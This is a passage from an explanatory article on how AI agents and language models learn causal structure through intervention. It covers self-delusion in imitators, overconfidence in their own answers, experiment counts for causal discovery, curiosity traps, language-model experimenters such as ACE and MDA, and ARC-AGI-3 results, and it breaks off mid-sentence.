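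Li and colleagues' remedy is to carry out only the first part of the chosen sequence and then decide again. This outperformed earlier methods on the six hardest environments in OGBench, a benchmark of long tasks that agents learn from recorded data. In the forest, deciding again would let the agent look at the bear before hugging it, which could raise its reward from 0.25 to 0.5, but the agent would already have given up the 0.6 at home. The guarantee Li and colleagues prove for this remedy is useful when the same sequence always leads to similar results, but a hug in the forest can earn 1 point or lose half a point.

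### A prize, a frog and an expert

In the cases so far, the model or critic lacked something that influenced the recorded actions. A *sequence model*, which predicts each item in a sequence from those before it, can have access to the whole record and still go wrong once it starts producing part of that record itself. Language models are sequence models, and so are some programs that learn to act by imitating recorded behaviour.

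*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with an example in which one box contains a prize and another contains a frog. Each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A sequence model learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

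The model correctly predicts that the expert will open each box half the time and will always find the prize. Now the model has to act in the expert's place. It has no reason to prefer either box, so it picks box 1 at random. If it treats this action as evidence, in the same way as the expert's, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{prize in 1} \mid \text{open 1}) = \frac{1 \times \frac{1}{2}}{1 \times \frac{1}{2} + 0 \times \frac{1}{2}} = 1$$

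Each product starts with the chance that the expert would open box 1, which is 1 if the prize is in box 1 and 0 if it is in box 2. Picking box 1 at random has led the model to assign probability 1 to the prize being there. It would have done the same for box 2 if it had picked that one. Ortega and colleagues call this *self-delusion*.

The expert's choice was evidence because the location of the prize caused it. The model chose without knowing the location, so its action has to count as an intervention. This removes the 1 and 0 from the formula and leaves the original probability:

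$$P(\text{prize in 1} \mid do(\text{open 1})) = P(\text{prize in 1}) = \frac{1}{2}$$

The model can still learn from what it finds. If it opens box 1 and sees a frog, it can conclude that the prize is in box 2. With the other update, it would have given the frog a probability of zero, and its next beliefs would be undefined under Bayes' rule.

### How losing can increase confidence

Real experts make mistakes, and an agent usually gets more than one attempt. Ortega and colleagues also simulate a machine with five arms, where the best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. An imitator that doesn't know which arm is best starts with a probability of 20% for each. These figures imply the following probabilities that arm 3 is the best one:

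| How the imitator treats its own pull of arm 3 | Before the pull | After the pull, before the result | After a loss | After a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **As evidence** | 20% | 60% | 33% | 82% |
| **As an intervention** | 20% | 20% | 8% | 43% |

If the imitator treats its own pull as evidence of which arm is best, it is more confident in arm 3 after losing than it was before trying it. The expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if that arm is the best, while a loss is only three times as likely if the arm is not the best. Each losing pull therefore doubles the imitator's odds in favour of that arm over any other, so further losses can't correct the mistake.

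The paper shows three runs of 20 pulls for each method, with arm 1 as the best arm. One imitator that treated its actions as evidence chose arm 3 on 19 of its 20 pulls, although that arm paid out only five times. Another settled on arm 2, and the third found arm 1. All three imitators that treated their actions as interventions mostly pulled arm 1 by the end. Six runs are too few to measure how often each method fails, but the results match the arithmetic.

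When the imitator treats its actions as interventions here, it is in effect using Thompson sampling, the method from the casino simulations. The difference is that the imitator draws a guess about which arm is best and then acts as the expert would if that guess were true.

Ortega and colleagues warn that telling a sequence model what result to achieve can cause a similar error. In the forest example, suppose a model trained on the agent's record is asked for actions that go with earning 1 point. It will always go to the forest, because the agent never earned 1 point at home. But asking for 1 point does not affect whether there is a teddy in the forest.

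### Asking the expert what they would have done

To train an imitator that avoids self-delusion, Ortega and colleagues propose having it act during training while an expert comments. With the two boxes, training would work like this:

1. Hide the prize at random and tell the expert, but not the imitator, where it is.
2. Have the imitator give a probability to each action the expert might take, then draw its own action from those probabilities.
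3. Ask the expert what they would do, and adjust the imitator to make that answer more probable. This is *counterfactual teaching*, because nobody carries out the expert's action.
4. Carry out the imitator's action, and adjust its predictions to make the observed result more probable. This is *factual teaching*.
5. Add the imitator's action and the result to its record, but not the expert's answer.

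The imitator chooses its box without knowing where the prize is, so over many rounds it finds the prize there half the time and learns to predict a 50% chance after its own choice. If it finds a frog in box 1 and gets a second attempt, the expert always recommends box 2, so the imitator learns to switch. Ortega and colleagues prove that an imitator with a flexible enough model, trained perfectly in this way, treats all its past actions as interventions.

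This method needs an expert who can answer questions during training. Ortega and colleagues regarded learning from recordings alone as an open problem. If the imitator opens box 1 but the recorded expert opened box 2, the recording doesn't show what the imitator would have found. Switching to a recording where the expert opened box 1 doesn't help, because the prize was in a different place that time. More recordings would not solve this without assumptions about what the expert knew.

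### When observations reveal what the expert knew

Self-delusion does little harm if the imitator can see almost everything that guided the expert. Suppose, in a variant that is not in the paper, that a label on the boxes names the right one 99% of the time. After choosing the labelled box, a self-deluding imitator assigns a 100% probability to the prize being inside, when it should assign 99%. If the label is right only 60% of the time, the imitator still assigns 100%, so its error grows from 1 to 40 percentage points. Ortega and colleagues accept that in many practical settings the observations are informative enough to make the effect negligible.

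A language model will probably have more trouble in conversations where important facts are missing. The words the model writes are its actions, and the user's words are its observations. A person who writes that a restaurant serves cheeseburgers has probably seen the menu, so in the training text the statement is evidence about the menu. If the model writes the same sentence as a guess, having written it should not make the model more confident that it is true.

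Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then asked again with its first answer either shown or hidden. In some conditions they added advice that supposedly came from another language model. Across all conditions, Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see the first one and 32.5% when it could not.

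On the questions without advice, seeing its own earlier answer gave Gemma no new information about the city, so its confidence should have stayed the same. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average confidence was within 0.001 of the ideal when the earlier answer was hidden, but 0.21 too high when it was visible. Gemma also never changed its answer when it could see the earlier one.

Simple copying does not explain this well. In an easier task, choosing which of two numbers was even, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the model's first answer with the wrong one. The model changed these wrong answers 74.5% of the time, but changed its own visible answers only 8.8% of the time.

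A model that treated its own answer as evidence would show this overconfidence, but so would one that tended to stay consistent, which is how Kumaran and colleagues interpret it. They also found that Gemma overreacted to opposing advice, which self-delusion does not explain. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma changed its confidence about 2.6 times as much as an ideal reasoner would. Two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and o1-preview, also tended to keep their first answers when they could see them. The models were answering questions rather than acting in an environment, so they had no results that could show them a first answer was wrong.

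## Can an agent's actions reveal how the parts of its environment affect one another?

Even a correct transition model may not reveal how an action brings about its effects. Suppose a robot pulls a lever, and then a pump starts and a lamp lights. The lever may control both the pump and the lamp, or it may control only the pump, which then powers the lamp. The difference matters if the pump breaks or the robot finds another way to start it.

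People use causal links to plan actions they have never seen anyone perform. Lansdell (2020), in *Towards Intervention-Centric Causal Reasoning in Learning Agents*, describes a broom falling against a switch and a light then coming on. Someone who sees this can work out that pressing the switch by hand would also turn on the light, because it doesn't matter what moved the switch.

### Two lamps that usually match

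Imagine two lamps, X and Y, that are each on half the time and match 80% of the time. X might affect Y, Y might affect X, or a hidden switch might affect both. An agent that only watches sees the same frequencies in all three cases. It can tell them apart by setting the lamps itself:

| | Y is on when the agent sees X on | Y is on when the agent turns X on | X is on when the agent turns Y on |
|---|---|---|---|
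| **X affects Y** | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| **Y affects X** | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| **A hidden switch affects both** | 80% | 50% | 50% |

Suppose the agent turns X on and finds Y on only half the time. It now knows that X does not affect Y. It still can't tell whether Y affects X, because setting X overrides anything that would normally affect it. If the agent can rule out a hidden switch that controls both, the match it saw earlier must come from Y affecting X. Otherwise it has to set Y as well.

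With three variables, watching sometimes reveals the directions of cause and effect. Suppose that smoke and burglars can each set off an alarm but are otherwise unrelated. When the alarm sounds, burglars are more common if there is no smoke, because something must have set it off. If there are no hidden causes, this pattern normally arises only when smoke and burglars both affect the alarm. But Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2004), in *N−1 Experiments Suffice to Determine the Causal Relations Among N Variables*, point out that watching reveals none of the directions when every pair of variables is directly linked.

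### Fifteen experiments or five

Textbooks sometimes recommend testing whether one variable directly affects another by holding everything else fixed. This quickly becomes impractical. For ten genes that can each be at a low, medium or high level, Eberhardt and colleagues calculate that it could take 295,245 experiments to find all the links.

"N-1 Experiments Suffice to Determine the Causal Relations Among N Variables" proves the result in its title for any $N$ greater than two, so nine experiments are enough for ten variables. Each experiment randomises one variable and records all of them. When the agent randomises X, any variable that varies with X must be affected by it, directly or through other variables. The same data show which of the remaining variables are directly linked, though often not in which direction. Once the agent has randomised all the variables but one, it has found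 every link and randomised at least one of the two variables in each, so it knows the direction of every link.

Fewer experiments are not always enough. If the agent stops after $N-2$ experiments, it has never set two of the variables. If these two are linked and both affect all the rest, the agent can't tell from the data which one affects the other. Choosing each experiment based on earlier results can save time in easier cases, but it can't reduce the number needed in this worst case.

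An agent that can randomise many variables at once needs far fewer experiments than one that randomises a single variable at a time. In *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012) prove that about $\log_2(N) + 1$ experiments are enough for $N$ variables, and that this many are necessary in the worst case. With 16 variables, the agent needs 5 experiments instead of 15.

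One way to arrange the experiments is to number the 16 variables from 0 to 15 in binary, so that each has a four-digit code such as 0110. The agent runs one experiment for each digit, independently randomising every variable that has a 1 in that position. Any two codes differ in at least one digit, and in the experiment for that digit the agent randomises only one of the two variables, so it can check whether that variable directly affects the other. When it randomises both, it learns nothing about a link between them.

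If the check finds no effect, there may still be an arrow in the other direction. To detect it, the agent needs another experiment in which it randomises only the other variable, or neither. The agent randomises the variable with the code 1111 in all four experiments, so it needs a fifth in which it observes without randomising anything. If the agent can randomise at most four variables at a time, the paper's formula gives seven experiments.

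These counts rely on the strong assumptions that the variables have no hidden common causes, that no variable affects itself through a loop, and that no effects cancel out exactly. They also require that the agent can set every variable and that each experiment yields enough data, perhaps hundreds of trials or more, to show without error which variables are related. Eberhardt and colleagues acknowledge that scientists typically can't rule out hidden common causes. In that case, more than $N-1$ experiments are generally necessary, and the researchers had no formula for how many.

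### When a command moves more than one thing

A robot can move a box only by sending commands to its motors, and these may affect several objects or none. Suppose a robot pushes box A and box B moves too. A may have pushed B, or the robot's elbow may have knocked B directly. If the robot assumes that it moved only A, it may infer a link between the boxes that doesn't exist. The elbow case violates Woodward's conditions because the robot's action affects B by a route that bypasses A.

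An agent can also make the opposite mistake and miss a link that exists. Suppose a machine has two dials, and the first normally turns the second. If a faulty command sets each dial to its own random position, the positions will be unrelated, and an agent that thinks it set only the first dial will conclude that the first dial doesn't affect the second.

Lansdell tested how much it helps to know what an intervention acted on. In one set of simulations, three lights could be connected in two ways. In both, light 1 always turned on light 2 one step later. Either light 2 then turned on light 3 one step later, or light 1 turned on light 3 two steps later. If nothing else ever turns on light 2, the lights come on in the same order with the same timing in both arrangements, so watching them can't distinguish the two. Turning on light 2 alone can, because light 3 follows only if light 2 controls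 it.

Lansdell trained a neural network to name the right arrangement after ten observations. In one version, the network saw the lights as blurred spots in an image. It learned the task in a few thousand trials when the image also marked which light something outside the system had turned on, and in about 50,000 trials without the marks. It may have been able to learn without them because there were only two arrangements to choose between.

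In a second task, the agent had to work out how to make the intervention itself. For 20 steps, it watched an object bounce around a small grid, where touching one of three buttons opened a door. The agent then had ten steps to steer a different object to the right button and reach the door, which was too few to try every button. It could not copy the movements it had seen, because the first object could move diagonally and its own could not. After about 200,000 trials, it usually succeeded. This ability is narrower than that of the person who saw the broom, since the buttons were always in the same places and the agent only had to learn which of the three to visit.

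### What can the agent affect from here?

An agent can use an object in an experiment only if it can affect that object. A robot arm can move a cup within its reach but not one across the room. *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius, 2021) proposes a measure of how much an agent's next action can influence a particular object in the current situation.

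The measure uses *entropy*, written $H$, which expresses uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. An event with probability $p$ has

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

Let $s$ be the present state, $A$ an action chosen at random, and $S'_j$ the next state of object $j$. The agent's influence on the object is

$$C_j(s) = H(S'_j \mid s) - H(S'_j \mid A, s)$$

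The influence of an action on an object is the uncertainty about what the object will do, minus the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. Suppose a robot tosses a coin to decide whether to push a ball. If the ball moves when pushed and otherwise stays still, the influence is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If the ball is out of reach, knowing the action doesn't reduce the uncertainty, so the influence is 0. If a push moves the ball 90% of the time and the ball moves by itself 10% of the time, the influence is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

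To estimate how much an agent's action influences a real object, Seitzer and colleagues train a neural network to predict the object's next position from the state and the action. They draw 64 random actions and measure how much the prediction for each one differs from the average prediction. Random actions are enough to determine whether there is any influence, because any policy that gives every action some chance leads to the same answer.

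The influence measure was better at picking out the situations in which the agent could affect an object than a measure based only on how uncertain the object's next position was. In a simple task where the agent slid one object into another, the influence measure scored 0.98 out of 1 and the uncertainty measure 0.47. With a simulated robot arm that picked up objects, the scores were 0.96 and 0.73. The second comparison is less exact because the correct answers for the arm came from a rule of thumb about how far it could move in one step.

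The measure describes situations rather than individual actions, so an arm that is next to a cup and moves away still counts as having influence over the cup, because a different action would have moved it. The measure also doesn't show how objects affect each other. It could, however, help an agent find cleaner experiments, because the problem of the robot's elbow does not arise when the agent can influence box A but not box B. Seitzer and colleagues instead use the measure to reward agents for reaching situations in which they have influence, and report that this made learning more efficient in robotic tasks.

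### Doing nothing as a baseline

Much of what happens after an action would have happened anyway. For example, a boat might move 5 metres a minute with its motor running. The current could contribute 2 of those metres and the motor 3, or the current 4 and the motor 1. If the crew turn off the motor and the boat drifts 2 metres a minute, they can attribute the other 3 to the motor, assuming the two effects add up.

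Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *IADD-TR*, build this comparison into a transition model. Their model splits each step into two stages. The action first changes the state $s$ into an intermediate state, and then the environment carries on from there without any further action. Nobody observes the intermediate state, so many different splits would fit the same data. The researchers narrow them down by choosing a zero action, $a_0$, and requiring that it change nothing that is visible:

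$$\text{intermediate state after } (s, a_0) = s$$

Any change after a zero action is then due to the environment alone. The model learns this natural change from the zero actions in its data and attributes any remaining difference after other actions to those actions. This is reliable only if the agent has done nothing in enough different situations, including those its other actions lead to.

Liang and colleagues describe a self-driving car that accelerates early in a trip and brakes near its destination. A model trained on a limited number of these trips could learn to associate braking with being far along the road, and so learn that braking moves the car forward. They call this confounding, although the car's position is recorded. As with the reactor's fixed controller, the problem is that the actions vary too little at each position.

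The method reportedly earned rewards competitive with those of other methods on five simulated control tasks, and used data more efficiently. These rewards are only indirect evidence that the model correctly separated drift from the effects of the agent's actions, especially since the method also changes how the agent learns to value actions.

Some agents also have no action that does nothing, as Seitzer and colleagues note. For a robot arm that takes target positions as commands, "zero" may mean "move to position zero". Even an agent that can keep still is only observing while it does so. If two objects drift together, the agent needs to control one of them to find out whether it affects the other.

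### Rewarding an agent for proving itself wrong

In *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020) reward an agent for finding actions that expose errors in its causal graph. The agent acts in a small grid, where it must eat food to stay healthy and can collect keys to open chests. In two of the layouts, it nearly always picks up a key before it reaches food. Its food sensor also sometimes shows food where there is none. A model trained on the agent's experience therefore wrongly learns that holding a key helps to restore health.

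To correct the mistake, the agent has to use up its key on a chest and then eat without one. It has no reason to do this on purpose if it acts at random or simply pursues the game's ordinary reward. Volodin and colleagues tried three other rewards:

- **Edge:** The agent earns a reward for making a supposed cause high while its supposed effect stays low, such as having many keys and poor health.
- **Node:** The agent earns a reward for setting one variable to a chosen value while changing its other behaviour as little as possible.
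- **Loss:** The agent earns a reward whenever the model's predictions are wrong.

After each round, the researchers retrained the model on all the data and computed a new reward from it. With the ordinary reward or random actions, the agent hardly ever found the correct graph in the two misleading layouts. The new rewards helped it find the graph more often, and Loss worked best. Edge and Node were quick once they had picked the right link or variable to test, but they often picked the wrong one, and did so more often as the environment became more complicated.

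The researchers gave the agent considerable help by programming the list of variables by hand. The model counted one variable as a cause of another if it helped to predict the other's value one step later. This tests only prediction, but the agent's new behaviour made it harder for a variable to pass the test by coincidence.

### How much can one pull of a lever teach?

Another approach is to choose the experiment that is likely to narrow down the possible explanations the most. This is called maximising *expected information gain*, an idea that Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, traces to work by Lindley in 1956. If $M$ stands for the unknown correct hypothesis, the expected gain from an experiment is

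$$H(M) - \mathbb{E}[H(M \mid \text{result})]$$

This is the agent's uncertainty about the hypotheses now, minus the uncertainty it expects to have after seeing the result. It is the same calculation as for influence, with a hypothesis in place of the action.

Suppose an agent has two equally likely hypotheses about a lever. Under the first, a light comes on with probability 0.9 after a pull, and under the second, with probability 0.1. The agent starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. If the light comes on after a pull, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 0.9, and if it stays off, the probability of the second rises to 0.9. The remaining uncertainty is $H(0.9) = 0.47$ bits either way, so one pull gives the agent 0.53 bits of information about which hypothesis is true.

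A second lever for which the hypotheses predict probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 would yield only 0.03 bits, so the agent should pull the first one. Each repeat of the experiment yields less information on average. A second pull of the first lever adds about 0.21 bits on average, because the agent will often already be fairly sure which hypothesis is correct.

### Why curiosity gets stuck in front of static

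It is tempting to replace this calculation with something simpler and reward the agent for being surprised. Volodin and colleagues' Loss reward does this, and they note its similarity to earlier methods that reward curiosity. The trouble is that some things are surprising and teach nothing. Suppose that next to the lever there is a screen that shows the result of a new coin toss every second:

| | Average surprise | Expected information gain |
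|---|---|---|
| **Lever, before any pulls** | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
| **Lever, once the agent knows which hypothesis is right** | 0.47 bits | 0 |
| **Screen, at any time** | 1 bit | 0 |

Surprise here is how improbable the result was under the agent's own predictions, on a logarithmic scale. At first, the lever and the screen are equally surprising. The lever becomes less surprising as the agent learns about it, but the screen does not, so an agent that seeks surprise will end up watching coin tosses for ever. Measuring surprise by squared prediction error, as Volodin and colleagues do, has the same result, because the average error settles at 0.09 for the lever and stays at 0.25 for the screen.

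An agent that seeks information gain ignores the screen because both hypotheses give the same prediction for it. The influence measure gives the screen no weight either, because nothing the agent does affects the coin. Seitzer and colleagues' comparison measure did poorly because it couldn't distinguish an object the agent could move from one that was merely unpredictable.

But an agent that relies on information gain can miss patterns that none of its hypotheses allow for. If the screen actually shows a repeating pattern but both hypotheses predict heads half the time, the expected gain is zero and the agent never looks at the screen. Prediction errors can then be a sign that all the hypotheses are wrong. An agent needs some way to notice such errors and come up with new hypotheses, without being drawn to every source of noise.

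### Teaching a language model to choose experiments

*Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (Cooper and Velasquez, February 2026) trains a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to choose which variable to set and to what value. ACE is given the correct causal graph from the start, so it only has to learn the equations that describe, for example, how strongly one variable affects another.

At each step, the language model receives a description of the graph, the current error for each variable and the latest experiments, and proposes four interventions. The system tries each one in the simulated environment and uses the results to update a copy of its equations. It scores the interventions mainly by how much they reduce the error, with small bonuses for variety and for working on poorly understood variables. It keeps the results of the highest-scoring intervention and trains the language model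 to prefer that proposal to the lowest-scoring one.

Rewarding a reduction in error, rather than the error itself, avoids the noise trap, because watching a coin toss doesn't improve any equation. But the reward shrinks as the equations improve. Cooper and Velasquez found that the average gain fell about 500-fold during training, while the ranking of the candidate interventions stayed much the same, so they train on comparisons between candidates. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that learns from the size of the reward, did little better than choosing interventions at random.

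The main test had five variables. X1 affects X2, both affect X3, and X4 affects X5. Without intervention, X2 is almost exactly $2 \times X1 + 1$, so observation alone reveals little about how much X1 and X2 each contribute to X3. The agent has to set X2 to values that don't follow from X1 to separate their effects. ACE learned to make 99.8% of its interventions on X1 and X2 without being told to.

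ACE's total error across the five variables had a median of 0.61 over five runs. A method that maximised expected information gain one step at a time had a median of 1.99 over three runs, and random choice had 2.21. ACE's average error was higher than its median, at 0.92, because in one run it failed to learn how X4 affects X5.

With 30 variables, the results are less clear. ACE's lowest error during training averaged 1.95, compared with 5.80 for random choice. But by the end of training, ACE's error had risen to an average of 4.13, with a standard deviation of 3.61 over only three runs, while random choice finished at 5.85. To stop training when the error was lowest, a user would need to know that it was about to rise.

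ACE also carries out more experiments than its stated budget suggests. At each step it tries four interventions on the environment, but the budget counts only the one it keeps. Cooper and Velasquez reply that the extra trials are only for training, though in a laboratory someone would have to carry them all out. A version that tried four random interventions at each step, instead of four proposed by the language model, had an error of 2.10, so the extra trials alone don't explain the improvement.

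### Letting a language model suggest the hypotheses

Murphy's Model Discovery Agent, or MDA, from August 2026, uses a language model to suggest hypotheses and leaves the choice of experiments to a numerical method. It doesn't start with the correct causal graph. It works in a loop:

1. Fit each candidate model to the data so far, and give it a weight according to how well it explains them, with a penalty for complexity.
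2. If even the best model predicts poorly, ask the language model for new candidates and drop the weakest.
3. Choose the experiment on which the candidates disagree most, as an approximation to expected information gain.
4. Run the experiment, add the result to the data and start again.

The second step handles the case where all the current hypotheses are wrong. The language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, can keep revising earlier candidates, so it doesn't have to find the right answer in one attempt.

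Murphy tested MDA on three kinds of simulated system. In the chemistry tests, it had to find the formula for the speed of a reaction from seven quantities it could control, including temperature, acidity and the concentrations of several substances. It started with 3 measurements and chose 22 more. In the diabetes tests, it started with 2 combinations of meals and insulin for each of 30 virtual patients, chose 4 more, and then had to predict the patient's glucose under 12 new ones. In the neuron tests, it chose which electrical pulses to apply to the neurons.

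In all three, MDA needed fewer experiments than the other methods to make good predictions. It also did better than the language model did when predicting the results directly, even when the model received the data from MDA's experiments. The chemistry comparison covers only 115 of the 171 runs attempted, because one version of a rival system, LLM-AutoSciLab, could not be scored at every stage in the rest.

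Results for individual reactions are more mixed. For one reaction that depends on temperature and an inhibitor, MDA's formula had an error of 0.033 after 15 experiments, within the benchmark's limit of 0.05, while LLM-AutoSciLab's had an error of 0.750. For another reaction, which depends on concentration in an unusual way, MDA's error was 0.115 and LLM-AutoSciLab's was 0.018.

Murphy warns that accurate predictions for new experiments do not show that a model has the right causes. For example, MDA's formula for the inhibitor reaction passed the prediction test, but it multiplied the correct formula by extra terms for acidity and two substances, none of which affects that reaction's speed. A causal graph based on MDA's formula would therefore include three false arrows.

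## Do trained agents, including language models, experiment well?

Researchers built ACE and MDA specifically to choose experiments. Most trained agents instead learn to win games, complete tasks or predict text, and any skill at experimenting is a by-product. An agent might also do well without experimenting if it already knows how its environment works. How much it would need to know can be worked out mathematically.

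### What an adaptable agent must know

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any agent that does well under a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. The changes are interventions, such as fixing a variable's value or shifting it by a set amount, and random mixtures of these. The agent knows which change has happened but must decide without practising in the changed environment. Its regret, the gap between its expected result and the best possible one, is measured only on that decision.

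The proof reconstructs the causal model from the agent's decisions. For example, suppose the agent plays a game with the two lamps X and Y, earning 1 point for correctly guessing whether Y is on. An outsider wants to know the probability $p$ that Y is on after someone turns X on, but can see only the agent's guesses. The outsider announces that someone will turn X on with probability $q$, and will otherwise switch Y off. The overall chance that Y is on is then $q \times p$.

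An agent that guesses optimally switches its guess from "off" to "on" when $q \times p$ exceeds 0.5. If it switches at $q = 0.625$, then $p = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8$. Y is normally on only half the time, so the outsider has learned that X affects Y without looking at the lamps.

The agent doesn't have to be perfect. If its average score can fall up to 0.02 points short of the best possible, it could change its guess anywhere between $q = 0.6125$ and $q = 0.6375$, and the outsider can still tell that $p$ is between about 0.78 and 0.82. Richens and Everitt prove that when this shortfall, called regret, is small, the error in the reconstructed model grows in proportion to it, although the outsider may miss weak causal links. They also prove the converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model can find a good policy for any such change.

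The full result holds only if the agent can cope with interventions on every variable in the environment and the best decision depends on how the environment behaves. It also does not cover some rare, finely balanced environments. An agent that copes with fewer interventions may have learned only part of the causal model.

Richens and Everitt show that the agent's policy contains the same information as a causal graph, though the agent doesn't need to store the graph itself. They don't show how the agent acquired this information. It might have experimented, or its designers might have built in the right assumptions. But if the training data do not identify the causal model, no amount of training on those data will teach it to the agent.

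The proof also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, as when a doctor sorts patients by risk, so it doesn't cover agents that act on their environment to see what happens. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such agents, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that, according to its title, extends it to them.

In Richens and Everitt's example, a doctor moves to a ward where the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. If the doctor can't run trials there, they need to know beforehand how the treatment affects the patients' diseases. A doctor who could run trials might start out ignorant and still learn to make good decisions. The theorem therefore sets a minimum for what an agent must know when it cannot experiment, and an agent that experiments well can begin with less.

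### Can agents pick up the habit of experimenting?

In *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019), Dasgupta and colleagues trained agents on many small causal problems with different hidden graphs. The agents learned to choose informative interventions without a preprogrammed method for doing so.

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) found that agents can also learn to experiment by imitating recordings of someone else's experiments. When the agents could later act for themselves, they used the same strategies on new problems.

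A model can copy the strategy "change one thing at a time and see what follows" from recordings, as it can any other pattern of behaviour. This differs from the example of the colour-blind watcher, who could not learn which button to press by watching, because the watcher was trying to learn the effect of a particular button. A model that has copied the strategy learns such effects from its own interventions, as long as it doesn't treat its own choices as evidence the way self-deluding imitators do.

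Other early agents were less flexible. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes experiments from 2022 in which agents trained by reinforcement learning or imitation learned the causal structures from their training but could not handle new ones.

### Which objects turn on the machine?

People often explore by thinking of possible explanations and then choosing actions that would tell them apart. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, call this *hypothesis-driven exploration*. Psychologists study it with a machine that switches on when someone places certain "active" objects on it. The machine may follow an "any one" rule, where a single active object is enough, or an "all together" rule, where it needs every active object at once.

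Suppose there are four objects, and at least two of them are active. A careful experimenter could first put each object on the machine alone. Under the "any one" rule, these four tests reveal both the rule and the active objects. If the machine never comes on, the rule must be "all together", and the experimenter can then put on all the objects except one, leaving out each in turn. The machine will stay off whenever the missing object is active. The "all together" case therefore takes eight tests instead of four, but it doesn't require difficult reasoning.

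GX-Chen and colleagues gave this task to language models in 2025. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* reports that the models reliably found "any one" rules but failed on "all together" ones. Adults have a similar bias, while young children are more open to both rules. In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022), children exploring such a machine performed about 12 actions on average under either rule.

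The earlier research on adults showed them a fixed series of tests. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, let 102 adults choose their own, with two active objects among four. They gave the same task to six language models, with 24 attempts at each rule. An attempt counted as successful if the person or model named both the right rule and exactly the right objects:

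| | "Any one" rule | "All together" rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Adults choosing their own tests** | 94% | 67% |
| **GPT-5** | 100% | 92% |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 96% | 63% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 79% | 42% |
| **DeepSeek Reasoner** | 100% | 33% |
| **o4-mini** | 75% | 25% |
| **DeepSeek Chat** | 46% | 4% |

Every model did worse on the "all together" rule, but GPT-5 did only slightly worse and still did better than the average adult. The newest of these models is more than a year old, so the bias may be even smaller in current ones. Samiei and colleagues say that language models lag behind the top people on this rule, but they defined the top people as those who answered correctly, so the number of tests is a fairer comparison. In successful attempts, GPT-5 used 10.4 tests on average, adults used 11.2, and the top people used 8.5.

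Samiei and colleagues also separated choosing tests from interpreting the results. Another 102 adults each watched the tests and results of someone in the first group. Under the "all together" rule, 45% of the watchers identified the right objects, compared with 69% of the people who had chosen the tests. Both groups had the same evidence, so better data cannot explain the difference. The people who chose a test probably had a question in mind when they saw its result.

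A third group proposed tests but received the results of someone else's tests. Only 12% of this group identified the right objects, which suggests that planning experiments is of little use without seeing their results.

Samiei and colleagues report that language models did not consistently benefit from choosing their own tests. A model that gives the wrong answer may have chosen poor tests or misread good ones. GX-Chen and colleagues reduced the bias by making a model list possible rules and eliminate those the evidence contradicted, which suggests that misreading the evidence was part of the problem. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) focuses on the choice of tests. It has a model alternately guess the rule and test it, and counts how many tests fit the model's current guess and how many do not.

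Language models don't show human biases in every kind of causal reasoning. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases* compared more than 20 language models with people on questions about two causes of one effect, which they answered without running experiments. Most of the models did not make the typical human mistakes.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation for testing AI systems. An agent sees the screen and is told which actions it may take, but has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. In one game, clicking a square changes it to the next colour in a sequence, and in later levels a click may also change nearby squares. The agent has to work out that other squares on the screen show the colours to aim for. There are 4,096 places to click, so trying them all is slow. The score depends on how many actions the agent uses compared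 with people.

Scores have risen quickly. In *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026, revised in April), the Foundation reported a best score of 0.5% by a leading model. It later verified scores of 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 (*Claude Opus 5*, July) and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, September).

The Foundation obtained Astra's 62.7% with its standard *harness*, the software that passes the game's output to the model and the model's actions back to the game. The Foundation uses this harness to compare models because it is the same for every provider. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view.

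The model was the same both times, so the difference of 37 percentage points came from the harness. An agent that loses track of its earlier tests has to repeat them or guess, even if it chose them well. The lower score therefore underestimates what Astra can discover with better support. The higher score measures Astra and OpenAI's software together, and doesn't show how other models would do with similar help.

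An agent is unlikely to score well without discovering many of the hidden rules, so a high score is good evidence that it can learn by acting. But the score doesn't separate good experiments from good planning once the rules are known, or show how much the agent relied on general knowledge of video games, such as that keys tend to open doors.

The games are also deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. A single trial can answer a question that might take hundreds of trials in a noisy environment. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an agent would repeat tests or check for hidden common causes when it needs to.

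### What happens when the agent stops targeting its tests?

Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026), in *OPINE-World*, measured the contribution of exploration to ARC-AGI-3 scores by removing part of their system. OPINE-World uses a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, in a loop:

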